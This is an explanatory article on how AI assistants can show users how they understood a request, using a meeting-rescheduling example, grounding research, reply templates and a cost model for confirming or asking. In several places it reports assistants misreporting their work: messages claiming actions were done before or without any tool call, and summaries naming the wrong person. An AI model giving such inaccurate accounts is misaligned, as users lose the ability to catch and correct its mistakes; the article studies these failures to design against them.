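# Telling users how an AI system understood their request and what it is doing

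## The messages a system sends about its own understanding

AI assistants that act for people, for example by changing a calendar or sending an email, also send messages about how they understood the request, what they are changing, or why they made a choice. A user who can see how the assistant understood a request has a chance to stop a mistake before it affects anyone else. Research on these messages draws on studies of human conversation, the spoken dialogue systems of the 1990s, and recent work with large language models (LLMs).

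Suppose that on Tuesday 8 December a user tells an office assistant, "Move my meeting with Sam to Friday and tell the team." The user is meeting Sam Ortiz this Thursday at 2 p.m. and Sam Reed next Wednesday. Friday could be the 11th or the 18th. "The team" could be a project mailing list of eight people or a department list of sixty. With two options for each of these three phrases, the request has eight possible readings, and the user probably noticed only the one they meant.

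*ACCORD* (2026), a paper on LLM agents (systems that use an LLM to take actions through other software), describes user prompts as often underspecified. It finds that agents often act on the wrong interpretation because they overlook context that would have shown what the user meant. In its example, a user asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist while the cart still holds three unrelated items from earlier browsing. The request does not mention the cart's contents, so an agent that doesn't check the cart will buy the unrelated items too.

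### The modules behind one reply

Six modules, each a part of the system with its own input and output, handle the request about Sam. The transcriber turns speech into text. The interpreter turns the text into an interpretation, which consists of the action, its objects and the values the system filled in, such as "Sam Ortiz" and "11 December". A structured record called the intermediate representation carries that interpretation to the modules that act. The planner puts the steps in order (find the meeting, check that Friday at 2 p.m. is free, move the meeting, then write to the team). The calendar tool and the mail tool carry out the steps, and the surrounding software, not the model, records actions as they happen in an execution log. Finally, the reply writer, usually an LLM, produces the text that the user reads.

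Products differ in how they separate understanding a request from acting on it. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the older design, in which a system fills the slots of a fixed form, called a frame, and acts once the form is complete. In *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (van Dam, 2025), an LLM receives the request and a description of the app's screens. It returns a tool call, an instruction that names a screen and the values to enter there, and the app executes it. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) points out that an application may combine many interacting models and tools, and that a change to any of them can change how the whole application behaves.

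Errors can occur at every stage, but the user mostly sees the output of the last one. The transcriber may turn "Sam" into "Pam". The interpreter may pick the wrong Sam from a perfect transcript, which is a misreading, an interpretation that differs from what the user meant. The mail server may reject the message. The reply writer may describe an unsent email as sent.

### Four kinds of message

The assistant can send four kinds of message about this request, and no single check covers them all.

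| Message | Sample | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reply: answers the request and states the interpretation | "I'll move your meeting with Sam Ortiz to Friday 11 December at 2 p.m. and email the project list." | The user's intention |
| Status update: says during the work what the system is doing or changing | "The meeting is now on Friday 11 December. Sending the email to the project list." | The execution log |
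| Completion report: says at the end what the system did | "I moved the meeting with Sam Ortiz to Friday 11 December at 2 p.m. and emailed the eight people on the project list." | The execution log |
| Process explanation: says why, or by what reasoning, the system reached its result | "I chose Sam Ortiz because that is your only meeting with a Sam this week." | The model's internal computation |

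Only the user can say whether the direct reply identifies the right Sam, because only the user knows which Sam they meant. The reply can also fail by stating a different interpretation from the one the calendar tool receives. A message is faithful when it matches the process or actions it describes. A faithful direct reply can still state a misreading, but it then serves its purpose by letting the user object.

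The log can show that the calendar tool moved a particular meeting to 11 December and that the mail server accepted a message to eight addresses, but not that this was the meeting the user had in mind. A completion report can therefore match the log in every detail even when the invitation went to the wrong Sam.

Process explanations are the hardest of the four to check. Anyone can open the calendar and confirm the stated reason, that the user has only one meeting with a Sam this week. But neither the calendar nor the log shows whether that fact led the model to choose Sam Ortiz, because that depends on the computation inside the model.

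### Grounding

The case for stating an interpretation comes from research on how people talk to each other. Clark and Brennan (1991) argued in *Grounding in Communication* that a speaker contributes to a conversation only when both parties establish that the listener has understood. They called this process grounding, and they called the mutual knowledge and beliefs it produces common ground. People stop grounding when they both believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and that criterion rises with the stakes. Sending an email to sixty colleagues therefore requires more evidence of understanding than moving a private reminder, which requires very little.

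They divide a contribution into two phases. In the presentation phase the speaker offers an utterance, and in the acceptance phase the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara then answers no. Alan spoke the whole question the first time, but he did not succeed in asking it until Barbara showed that she had understood.

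Clark and Brennan place the listener in one of four states. In state 0 the listener did not notice that anyone spoke, in state 1 noticed that someone said something, in state 2 heard the words correctly, and in state 3 understood what the speaker meant. The request about Sam goes wrong between states 2 and 3. "Sure, moving your meeting with Sam to Friday and telling the team" shows that the system received the user's words, but it fits all eight readings of them. "Sam Ortiz, Friday 11 December, project list" is evidence about meaning, because it contains details that the user never mentioned and can recognise as right or wrong.

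When people talk, the listener's next reply often shows how they understood the speaker, without any extra effort. Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a Marx Brothers joke. Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him, which immediately reveals the misunderstanding. An LLM can produce a fitting reply from the wording of a request alone, so a fluent and relevant answer from it is probably weaker evidence of a correct interpretation than the same answer from a colleague.

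*The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) applies the theory to machines. In its example, Don wants to copy two files into a directory named "public". He types a command for each file, and each time the system returns only a prompt. But Don has forgotten to create the directory, so the first command makes a file named "public" and the second overwrites it. He sees no error message because both commands are legal. Moving a meeting with the wrong Sam is the same kind of error. The calendar tool returns a success code because moving a meeting with Sam Reed is a valid operation.

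Brennan concluded that systems need to give positive evidence of how they processed a command, as well as error messages when a command fails. If the system had named its target, for instance by asking whether to overwrite the file "public", Don could have caught the problem himself. She and a colleague extended Clark's scheme to eight states for a machine, from not attending, through recognising the words and mapping them onto a command, to acting and reporting. Feedback at every state would be tedious, so they proposed that a system report the first state it fails to complete and, for risky commands, give positive evidence before the risk arises. A speech interface that misrecognises "Read email messages" as "Delete email messages" should ask before acting, because announcing the command may leave the user no time to interrupt.

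None of this requires a machine to understand as a person does. Brennan used "common ground" only for people and wrote of "shared context" when one party was a computer. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, do apply "common ground" to LLM agents, but in an operational sense, to mean that the user and agent are aligned on the goal, the current state and what is likely to happen. They treat grounding as happening before, during and after a task, and add that users must be able to state their goals and also verify how the agent interpreted them.

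LLMs send few messages about their own understanding unprompted. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions, cites earlier research by Shaikh and colleagues in which LLMs produced far fewer grounding acts than people and tended to proceed as if common ground already existed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) asks whether grounding survives when a long-running assistant compresses a conversation into stored memory and retrieves it in a later session to guide an action. For example, an assistant might keep the note "meets with Sam about the budget" but lose the fact that the user had specified which Sam.

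### How spoken dialogue systems confirmed a request

Telephone systems of the 1990s misrecognised speech so often that their designers had to build in confirmation, and they settled on two main forms. An explicit confirmation is a question asked only to check the system's understanding, such as "Did you say Friday?" An implicit confirmation includes that understanding in the next step, as in "Moving it to Friday. What time?" The explicit form adds a turn, and Jurafsky and Martin call it time-consuming and awkward, but the user can correct an error with a plain "no". The implicit form avoids the extra turn, but a user who meant Thursday has to ignore the question and correct the day it assumes.

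*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) measured the difference in 120 telephone dialogues between twenty people and two Dutch train-timetable systems. One system confirmed mostly implicitly, the other only explicitly. In one dialogue, a caller asked to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system asked what day the caller wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum. The caller repeated the right station, but the system's next question included Utrecht, and a later one included Zutphen.

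When an explicit confirmation contained an error, callers answered in 3.4 words on average, and 57 percent of the answers included a "no" or something like it. When an implicit confirmation was wrong, answers averaged 7.1 words and only 15 percent included a "no". Callers still usually corrected the error, but their longer, less regular sentences were harder for the software to recognise as corrections.

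These figures call for caution because only 29 of the 443 exchanges analysed involved a wrong implicit confirmation, and the two systems differed in prompt length and speech output. Krahmer and colleagues also excluded 44 other exchanges, including some in which the caller accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. The figures therefore describe only callers who reacted to an error.

Some systems used a confidence score to choose between the two forms. Jurafsky and Martin give a scheme with three rising thresholds, α, β and γ. Below α, the system rejects the utterance and says it did not understand. It confirms explicitly from α to β, implicitly from β to γ, and not at all above γ. The score usually measures confidence in the transcription, which is a poor guide for the request about Sam. The transcribed word "Sam" can be almost certainly correct while Ortiz and Reed remain equally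 likely to be the person meant. Krahmer and colleagues found another source of error that a transcription score misses. Their timetable systems assumed that every caller wanted to travel today, and callers reacted to a wrong assumption much as they did to a misheard word. An interpreter that always takes "Friday" to mean the coming Friday has the same weakness.

### Trust and reliance

Trust here means the user's expectation that the system will do the task correctly, while reliance means acting on the system's output, or letting the system act, without checking. Users often rely on a system more or less than they trust it. Someone late for a train may let the assistant send an email despite having doubts, and someone who trusts the assistant may still check the recipients when there are sixty of them. Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability. If the assistant picks the right Sam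 nine times in ten, a user with calibrated trust expects a wrong Sam about one time in ten, and checks more carefully when a wrong Sam would do more harm.

Liao and Vaughan write that one purpose of transparency is to help users reach appropriate levels of trust and reliance. Bansal and colleagues note that users who cannot verify an agent's actions may over-rely on it and give it tasks it cannot do. Sending users more messages does not necessarily help. *Is That Clear?* raises the possibility that answering a clarifying question makes users feel better understood and so less inclined to verify the answer that follows, even if it still contains errors. This hypothesis is plausible, and if it is correct, a message can raise trust without making the system more accurate.

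Suppose the user meant Sam Ortiz, but the interpreter chose Sam Reed and the calendar tool moved the meeting with Sam Reed. One assistant fills in its completion report from the log, so the user sees Sam Reed's name and corrects the calendar. Another assistant has an LLM write the report from the conversation, where the user had mentioned Sam Ortiz. The LLM writes that the meeting with Sam Ortiz has been moved, and the user closes the window without noticing the mistake. Users can't tell from the wording whether the name came from the log or the conversation, so they can't tell whether the report would reveal a misreading. Reports do go wrong in practice. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a catalogue of errors in human-agent work that has a category for inadequate summaries after executed actions.

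## Building a reply from the interpretation the system acts on

An assistant that writes its completion report from the conversation can name the wrong Sam, and a direct reply sent before the assistant acts can contain the same mistake. The reply helps the user catch a misreading only if it is built from the interpretation that the calendar and mail tools will use. Whether it is depends on what each module passes to the next.

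### From transcript to reply

The transcriber produces a line of text, which isn't enough to act on, so the software adds context: today's date, the user's calendar, contacts and mailing lists, and the last few turns of the conversation. In a banking example from van Dam, "raise the amount to 40" changes a transfer if the transfer screen is open and a credit limit if the card screen is open. For the request about Sam, the calendar supplies the two candidate meetings.

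The interpreter then writes the intermediate representation, which must replace every vague phrase with a value that a tool accepts. *PACE* (2026), a paper on hidden conflicts in user requests, has a rule for dates in its test cases: resolve "this Friday" or "next Tuesday" against a reference date, then judge the request by the resulting date, not its wording. The rule calls for the "most natural interpretation", which doesn't help much when the phrase could naturally mean either of two Fridays.

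Ordinary code then validates the record before any tool runs, checking that the meeting exists, the new date is in the future, and every recipient has an address. In a case from *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent tried to email "Sergei Kuznetsov" and "Viktor Kuznetsov" by name, and the mail tool rejected both names as invalid addresses. The agent then wrote itself a guideline to look up each name, pick the best match by a fixed rule such as the most recent contact, log the choice, and ask the user if the match is still unclear. This guideline would be risky for the request about Sam, because the "most recent contact" rule could select Sam Reed and the choice would appear only in a log that the user never opens.

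*EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, treats a value as fabricated if a judge cannot trace it to any source, such as the user's words, an earlier tool result or a standard mapping like an airport's code. This check is useful, but both Sam Reed and Sam Ortiz would pass it, since both are in the calendar. Validation can catch impossible or invented values but not plausible values that are wrong, so the reply has to show plausible values to the user.

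Values can still change during execution, when the software turns the record into tool calls. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell calls (text commands to an operating system) that coding agents made in real work sessions on Windows. Claude Code's command tool altered 12.0 percent of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Among the calls whose backslashes changed, 80.7 percent ran the wrong action without reporting an error. A calendar call, which holds an identifier and a date, has little of the punctuation that causes these errors, so its error rate is probably much lower. Still, a message sent after the action should use the values the tool received, not those the model sent.

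### The record and a reply rendered from it

JSON is a text format made of named fields. A short record for the running example could look like this:

```json
{
  "heard": "Move my meeting with Sam to Friday and tell the team",
  "today": "2026-12-08",
  "actions": [
    {"tool": "move_event", "event_id": "evt_204",
     "new_start": "2026-12-11T14:00", "scope": "this_event"},
    {"tool": "send_mail", "list_id": "project", "about": "evt_204"}
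  ],
  "filled_in": ["event_id", "new_start", "scope", "list_id"]
}
```

The identifier `evt_204` refers to Thursday's meeting with Sam Ortiz. The `scope` field matters if the meeting repeats every week, because the system could move one meeting or the whole series. The last field lists the values the system inferred, which the user most needs to see.

A program builds the reply by filling in a template: "I'll move your meeting with [attendee] to [date and time] and email [list and size]." It looks up the attendee of `evt_204` in the calendar, writes the date out in words and counts the addresses on the list. The user reads, "I'll move your meeting with Sam Ortiz to Friday 11 December at 2 p.m. and email the project list (8 people)."

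The record deliberately has no field for Sam's name. Suppose the interpreter wrote "Sam Ortiz" in such a field but put the identifier of Sam Reed's meeting next to it. The calendar tool would use the identifier, and a reply built from the name would hide the error. The renderer should therefore read only the fields that the tools use, and use them to look up everything else. The email to the team should be built the same way, or eight people may read a different date from the one in the calendar.

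Other kinds of software use the same method. *NormCode* (2025), a language for AI plans, generates a prose version of each formal plan so that people who can't read the notation can check the plan before it runs. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) describes a data-analysis tool that uses fixed rules to compile its interface from a validated specification. When an LLM instead worked out the analysis afresh for each question, the scope the user asked for sometimes had no effect on the result, and no error appeared.

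A template covers only the fields its author thought of. It also misses anything a tool does by default. If the calendar tool notifies every invitee whenever a meeting moves, the reply will leave that out because it isn't in the record above. The builder has to add such defaults to the record.

### A reply written separately

Generating the reply in a separate LLM call is easier than building it from the interpretation the system acts on. One model call turns the request into tool calls, while another writes a friendly answer from the user's words. The two can run at the same time, so the answer may arrive sooner.

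On Tuesday 8 December, the interpreter sets `new_start` to the 11th. The call that writes the reply receives only the user's sentence and returns "Sure, I'll move your meeting with Sam to next Friday and let the team know." The calendar tool then moves the meeting to the 11th. A user who meant the 18th takes "next Friday" as agreement and stops checking, although the meeting is now a week too early and the project team has an email about it. A user who meant the 11th may think the system misread the request and change a date that was already correct.

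This can happen even when both calls work correctly. "Next Friday" is a reasonable paraphrase of "Friday" if the call writing the reply doesn't have the date. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which compares how models use tools, uses the term "parameter mismatch" for cases where an agent calls the tool it announced but with different values. An agent can also announce a call and never make it. *ToolCritic* (2025) illustrates a similar failure with a constructed dialogue in which the user confirms an alarm for 6:30 p.m. and the assistant replies that the alarm is set, without having called any tool.

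Giving the reply-writing call the same calendar and date would help only partly, because two calls with identical context can still resolve "Friday" to different dates. The mismatch goes away when one module resolves the date and every other module uses its result.

### Letting a model word the record

If templates sound stiff, a builder can have an LLM turn the finished record into a sentence. Large models do this well. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) tested nine models on turning small sets of structured facts into text, and used another LLM to score how closely each text matched the facts. On a scale of 1 to 5, the large models averaged 4.97 in English and the small ones 4.70. Across the four languages tested, the large models added or substituted a wrong entity in fewer than 1% of outputs.

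Kochelka and colleagues gave some models deliberately false facts, including a date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain. In one of the rare errors, Llama 4 Scout, a mid-sized model in their grouping, wrote the true year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value. This is worrying because an assistant writing a reply could make the same error with a meeting date. If the interpreter had mistakenly chosen Sunday the 13th, a model that also saw the word "Friday" might correct the date in the reply, and the user would never see the mistake.

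In *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), one LLM writes a plan and code that change a robot's path, and another explains the code, the plan and the parameter values to the user. The second LLM therefore works from what the robot will run, not from the user's request. Maurya and colleagues also observed that the plan and code were more consistent when the first LLM produced them in one step than in two. Participants rated the explanations 4.1 out of 5 for usefulness, but nobody tested whether the explanations matched the code.

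A reasonable compromise is to fix the values and let the model write the words around them. In the tests in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), a rule-based renderer produces simulated user messages that preserve every important value exactly, and a model can then rewrite them in a more conversational tone. In an assistant, code could check that the name, date, time and list all appear unchanged in the finished sentence, and send the plain template if one is missing.

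### Earlier designs

Before today's assistants, Wahde and Virgolin (2021) proposed in *The five Is* that a system map whatever the user says to an explicit sentence stating the intention, then carry out a sequence of readable steps, each with its own description, and draw its explanation from those steps. In their example, a user asks which city is the second largest in France. The system finds all the French cities, sorts them in ascending order of population and takes the second, so it returns the second smallest. The explanation includes the words "in ascending order", so a careful reader can find the mistake. A model writing an explanation from the question alone would probably have described the correct sort.

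*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) splits a task into a series of LLM prompts and lets users inspect and edit the result of each step. Twenty participants rated this as more transparent and controllable than a single prompt, and they got better results about 82 percent of the time. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses an LLM to turn a user's question about a model's behaviour into a query resembling SQL, the standard database language. The software runs the matching operation and fills a template with the result. It also deletes any record number in the query that the user didn't give. The largest model tested parsed 88 percent of questions exactly right, so a template could still accurately answer a question the user hadn't asked. *SQLucid* (2024) lets users fix a database query by editing its explanation, and its 30 participants worked faster and more accurately.

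### Which misreadings the reply must expose

The reply needs a different detail to expose each module's errors.

| Module | What can go wrong | What the reply must show |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriber | "Pam" for "Sam", or "Sunday" for "Friday" | The transcript, in quotation marks |
| Interpreter, people | Sam Reed for Sam Ortiz | The full name, and the meeting's old time if the name isn't enough |
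| Interpreter, dates | The 11th for the 18th | The weekday and the date |
| Interpreter, groups | The department list for the project list | The list's name and the number of people on it |
| Planner | Moving a whole weekly series | The scope of the change, such as "only this week's meeting" |
| Calendar and mail tools | A default that the record omits, such as notifying all invitees | The side effect |
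| Reply writer | A value that isn't in the record | Nothing in the reply exposes this, so the software must prevent it |

The transcriber's row is important when requests are spoken. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) had voice agents collect missing details from simulated callers. In three of the configurations, the agents got 42 to 69 percent of the values wrong at the first attempt. A text agent passed all 200 tasks, which suggests that the voice agents had trouble hearing and correcting the values, not understanding the task. Half of the values were hard by design, so error rates in everyday use should be lower. Agents got person names right under all three sound conditions in 30 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent for dates.

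A dictation system with a low overall error rate can still do poorly on names. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that every system it tested wrote names correctly less often than other words in English, although only one system's gap remained clear after a correction for multiple comparisons. Names made up 183 of the 10,776 words, so even that system's gap added only about 0.2 points to its total error rate. *From Text to Voice* (2026) reports that models given spoken requests often choose the right tool and fields but then fill in a misheard value.

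Dates are a different problem because models can miscalculate them. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested calendar arithmetic on hard cases such as clock changes and time zones. GPT-5-nano answered 73.2 percent of 500 realistic questions exactly right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 57.8 percent. Both models are small, and these questions are far harder than finding the next Friday. A builder can avoid calculation errors by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code, but code can't determine which Friday the user meant, so the reply still needs to state the date.

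### ConverseMR

In *Say It or Grab It?*, Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues (2026) built and tested ConverseMR, a system with most of these parts. It runs on a mixed-reality headset, which shows virtual panels in the real room around the wearer. The user double-pinches and says how a panel should behave, for example "Anchor the control panel to my head." A speech-to-text module transcribes the command, and an LLM (GPT 5.2) turns it into a JSON record with a fixed set of fields.

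Besides the transcript, the model receives a description of the available panels, the objects and surfaces in the room with their positions and sizes, and the user's location. It also receives the recent commands, the conversation so far and the current behaviour of each panel. This lets it interpret a command like "move it higher" or go back to an earlier arrangement.

| Fields in the record | What they hold |
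|---|---|
| `raw` | The transcript |
| `domain`, `target`, `targets`, `additional_commands` | The type of request, the panels it concerns, and further commands in the same sentence |
| `params` | The goal, what the panel attaches to, the reference object, the spatial relation, distances, visibility and movement |
| `trigger_condition`, `clear_triggers` | When the behaviour applies, such as only while the user is moving |
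| `conflict_resolution`, `conflicts_with_prior` | Whether the command adds to an earlier one or replaces it |
| `app_action`, `confidence`, `clarify_options` | Whether to apply, ask or undo, and the possible questions |
| `user_message`, `adaptation_summary`, `response_text` | Text about the change |

The record also has general `action` and `priority` fields, which are empty in the published examples. If the model's confidence is above 80 percent, the system applies the change and gives a spoken and written summary. Otherwise it asks a question. The user can undo a change at any time.

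The same model call writes both the summary and the parameters, so the summary is not generated from the parameters. The fixed format guarantees only that both fields exist. In one published example, the user asks to put the visual task on top of box three, and `user_message` is "Visual Task UI placed above Box 3", although the software has not yet moved anything. In another, the user wants the control panel to follow them. The parameters attach it to the torso, but the message is only "Control Task UI follows you", so a user who wanted it attached to the head could not tell from the message that the system had chosen the torso. One participant, P13, asked a panel to follow them while moving and was surprised when it stopped following whenever they stood still. "Follows you" could mean always or only while the user is moving, whereas a sentence generated from `trigger_condition` would have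 included "only while you are moving".

Twenty-four people tried three ways of arranging the panels while they searched for virtual keys in a room: by hand and menu, by voice with ConverseMR, and with both. They gave 988 voice commands, of which 10.4 percent needed clarification. After the 781 commands that led to a concrete result, the next step was as follows:

- In 32.4 percent of cases the participant replaced a property that the command had just set.
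- In 31.2 percent they refined the same panel further.
- In 27.7 percent they moved on to another panel.
- In 8.7 percent they repeated the command.

Participants explicitly restored an earlier arrangement only 15 times. They seem to have preferred giving a new command to undoing the last one.

These figures don't measure how often the system misread a command, because users also changed their minds. P4, for example, attached a panel to their torso, found it impractical and moved it to their head. The appendix gives a lower rate of immediate replacements, 13.4 percent of 543 consecutive pairs of applied commands, and Elahimanesh and colleagues don't explain the difference.

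Speech recognition was the weakest stage, getting only 49.1 percent of commands fully right and 13.5 percent entirely wrong. Yet when the system was confident and needed no clarification, the goal it recorded matched the user's goal 96.0 percent of the time, because the LLM corrected misheard words using the names of objects in the scene. This complicates the advice to quote the transcript, since quoting it every time would have shown users many errors that had no effect. It may be better to quote it only when the interpreter has changed a word or is unsure of one.

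Participants rated the combination of voice and hand control highest. Voice alone did about as well as hand control on seven of eight questions, but people felt they spent more time correcting mistakes with voice. P7 complained that the language model "gaslights me" by reporting an action it had not carried out. Others asked for clearer signs of what the system had understood and what it had changed.

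The study can't show whether the summary helped, because every voice command came with one. Comparing voice control with hand control doesn't isolate the summary's effect either, because the two differed in many other ways. Participants could also see the panels move, which may have told them more than the text did. The user who asks to move a meeting may not have the calendar open and can't see the team's inboxes, so the reply could be their only evidence of what the system did.

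### One component for all changes

A reply can name the source of a change only if the component that produces the reply has information about that source. Van Dam makes this argument for apps with a screen. Many such apps have a component called a ViewModel, which sits between the screen and the stored data. Van Dam recommends sending the assistant's calls through the ViewModel too. If the assistant's tools write to the data directly, the screen still updates, but the ViewModel receives the new value with no record of whether it came from a spoken request, so it can't give the right feedback. This design argument hasn't been tested, but the calendar example supports it.

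Suppose the assistant moves the meeting to Friday at 2 p.m., and a minute later Sam Ortiz moves it to 3 p.m. from another calendar. If the system writes its reply only by comparing the calendar before and after, it might say "I moved your meeting to Friday at 3 p.m." If all of the assistant's changes go through one component that records them, the record will include the move to 2 p.m. but not the move to 3 p.m., so the reply can be "I moved the meeting to Friday at 2 p.m. Someone has since changed it to 3 p.m."

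The same component can handle undo. *RaivenTracks* (2026) extends a system that makes charts from conversation. An LLM fills in a specification, and a compiler draws the chart from it by fixed rules. *RaivenTracks* saves versions of the specification, so a user can return to an earlier one and get the chart that matches it. An office assistant that saved versions of its records could restore the meeting to Thursday at 2 p.m., but the email would already have reached eight people.

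## Deciding whether to act, state the interpretation or ask first

The assistant can undo the calendar change but can't unsend the email, so the two actions may need different treatment. For each one, it can act silently, act and state its interpretation, or ask the user first.

### What each option costs

A short formula for expected loss lets us compare the options. Let *e* be the probability that the interpretation is wrong, and *H* the harm this does if nobody corrects it. Let *s* be the user's loss from reading a statement of the interpretation, and *a* the loss from answering a question, including the interruption. If the statement is wrong, the user corrects it with probability *c*, and undoing the action then adds a loss of *u*.

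| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act silently | *eH* |
| Act and state the interpretation | *s* + *e*[*cu* + (1 − *c*)*H*] |
| Ask first | *a* |

The user incurs *s* whether or not the interpretation is right. If it is wrong, they either correct it, which adds *u*, or miss the mistake and suffer the full harm. The last row holds only if the user's answer makes clear which interpretation is right.

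Suppose *e* = 0.1, *c* = 0.38, *u* = 10, *s* = 1 and *a* = 5, in units such as minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and only the correction rate of 38 percent comes from research, which the next section cites.

| Harm *H* | Silent | State | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.62 | 5 | Silent |
| 40 | 4 | 3.86 | 5 | State |
| 100 | 10 | 7.58 | 5 | Ask |

With these values, stating the interpretation has the lowest expected loss only when *H* lies between about 36 and 58. It is better than silence when *ec*(*H* − *u*) is greater than *s*, that is, when the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the time spent reading. At *H* = 40, the margin is so small that a slightly longer message, which raised *s* from 1 to 1.2, would make silence the better choice.

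The result also depends heavily on *e*. If the two Sams are equally likely, *e* is 0.5, and at *H* = 20 the expected loss is 10 for silence, 9.10 for stating and 5 for asking. At this *e*, stating never has the lowest expected loss. Silence does when *H* is below 10, and asking does when *H* is above 10. Stating an interpretation therefore suits an assistant that is usually right, but asking is better when two readings are equally likely, unless the stakes are tiny.

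The delay caused by asking also varies. A user who is still looking at the screen can answer in seconds, but if they have left for lunch, the work stops until they return.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Stating the interpretation saves money or time only because a correction replaces the loss *H* with the smaller loss *u*. An email sent to the wrong sixty people can't be taken back, so *u* effectively equals *H* and the formula becomes *s* + *e*[*cH* + (1 − *c*)*H*], which simplifies to *s* + *eH*. This is the expected loss from acting without telling the user, plus the time spent reading, so stating the action afterwards saves nothing, even if the user notices every mistake. A second email with an apology might limit the damage a little, but the sixty people will still have read the first one.

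For such an action, the choice is therefore between acting silently and asking first. Asking is better when *eH* is greater than *a*. With the values above, this means *H* must be greater than 50.

A builder can also make the action reversible for a short time. The mail tool could hold the email for a minute while the reply shows who will receive it. Cancelling a held email takes almost no effort, so the expected cost falls to *s* + *e*(1 − *c*)*H*. At *H* = 40 this is 3.48, less than for acting silently or asking first. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes users catch as many mistakes in one minute as they would with unlimited time. Brennan's warning that a user may have no time to interrupt an announced risky command also applies here.

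The order of the steps matters too. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancelled the flight, then found no suitable seat and told the user that the rebooking had failed. An office assistant would make the same mistake if it emailed the team about Friday at 2 p.m. before checking that the time was free. It should finish every check and every reversible step before it sends the email.

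### Estimating the chance of a misreading

The least reliable input to the formula is *e*, because the estimate usually comes from the same model that interpreted the request. ConverseMR, for example, applied a command when its model's confidence score was above 80 percent. Such a threshold works only if the score reflects how often the model is wrong.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who is Ben Stone?", a name that several characters share. When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged roughly 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt asked for an answer, the models typically gave one more than 95 percent of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked the most clarifying questions, did so for only about 5 percent of ambiguous questions.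 The second prompt probably explains part of this gap, since it told the models to answer.

A builder could add a separate step that asks the model whether the request is ambiguous, but many of the models also flagged clear questions as ambiguous. GPT-4 erred the other way, recognising about 90 percent of the clear questions but at most 27 percent of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them less likely to ask, which is a concern for an assistant that always has a calendar and a contact list in its context.

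Su and Cardie also compared the reasons models and people gave for ambiguity. Models pointed to shared names more often than people did, and to scope (how broad or narrow an answer the user wants) much less often. If this carries over to office requests, an assistant will be more likely to notice that there are two Sams than that "the team" could mean a project team or a whole department. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, so rates for current models may be quite different.

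A single confidence score also mixes two kinds of doubt. The assistant may be unsure how to find a free slot on Friday, or unsure which Friday the user meant, and only the second doubt calls for a question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the model report both its confidence that the next action will help and its uncertainty about the request, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). The agent asks when its uncertainty about the request reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

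Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of the requests. On the household tasks, the two-number method's F1 score was 73 percent higher than that of a single confidence score. F1 rewards asking when a detail is missing and not asking when none is. GPT-5.1's results depended heavily on the threshold and the task.

| Threshold | Household: questions that were needed | Household: incomplete requests caught | Shopping: questions that were needed | Shopping: incomplete requests caught |
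|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90.0% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.50 | 93.8% | 48.4% | 26.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.75 | 98.9% | 3.7% | 30.0% | 7.1% |

At a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking about household tasks. On the shopping tasks, most of its questions were unnecessary at every threshold. Half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked at random would have done better. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp did best on household tasks at 0.75, the threshold at which GPT-5.1 did very badly. Each figure comes from only about 100 tasks, but the differences are large enough that a builder should tune the threshold for each model and kind of task.

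GPT-5.1 was also overconfident about its actions. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the task and the prompting method. If a model puts *e* at 0.05 when the true rate is 0.4, then at *H* = 40 acting silently appears to have an expected loss of 2 and looks like the best choice. Its actual expected loss is 16, compared with 5 for asking. Matsnev measured confidence in completing the task, not in the interpretation, so the gap can't be used directly in the formula. But it suggests that a model's confidence shouldn't be the only check before a message based on a misreading goes to sixty inboxes.

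Another common way to estimate confidence is to run the model several times and see whether the answers agree, but repeated runs can miss valid interpretations. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) used database questions that each had two or three valid interpretations and sampled ten answers per question from a small model, Qwen3 4B. The ten answers never covered all the valid interpretations of a question. Ten runs that all choose Sam Ortiz may therefore reflect the model's tendency to favor one interpretation, and be little evidence that the request was clear.

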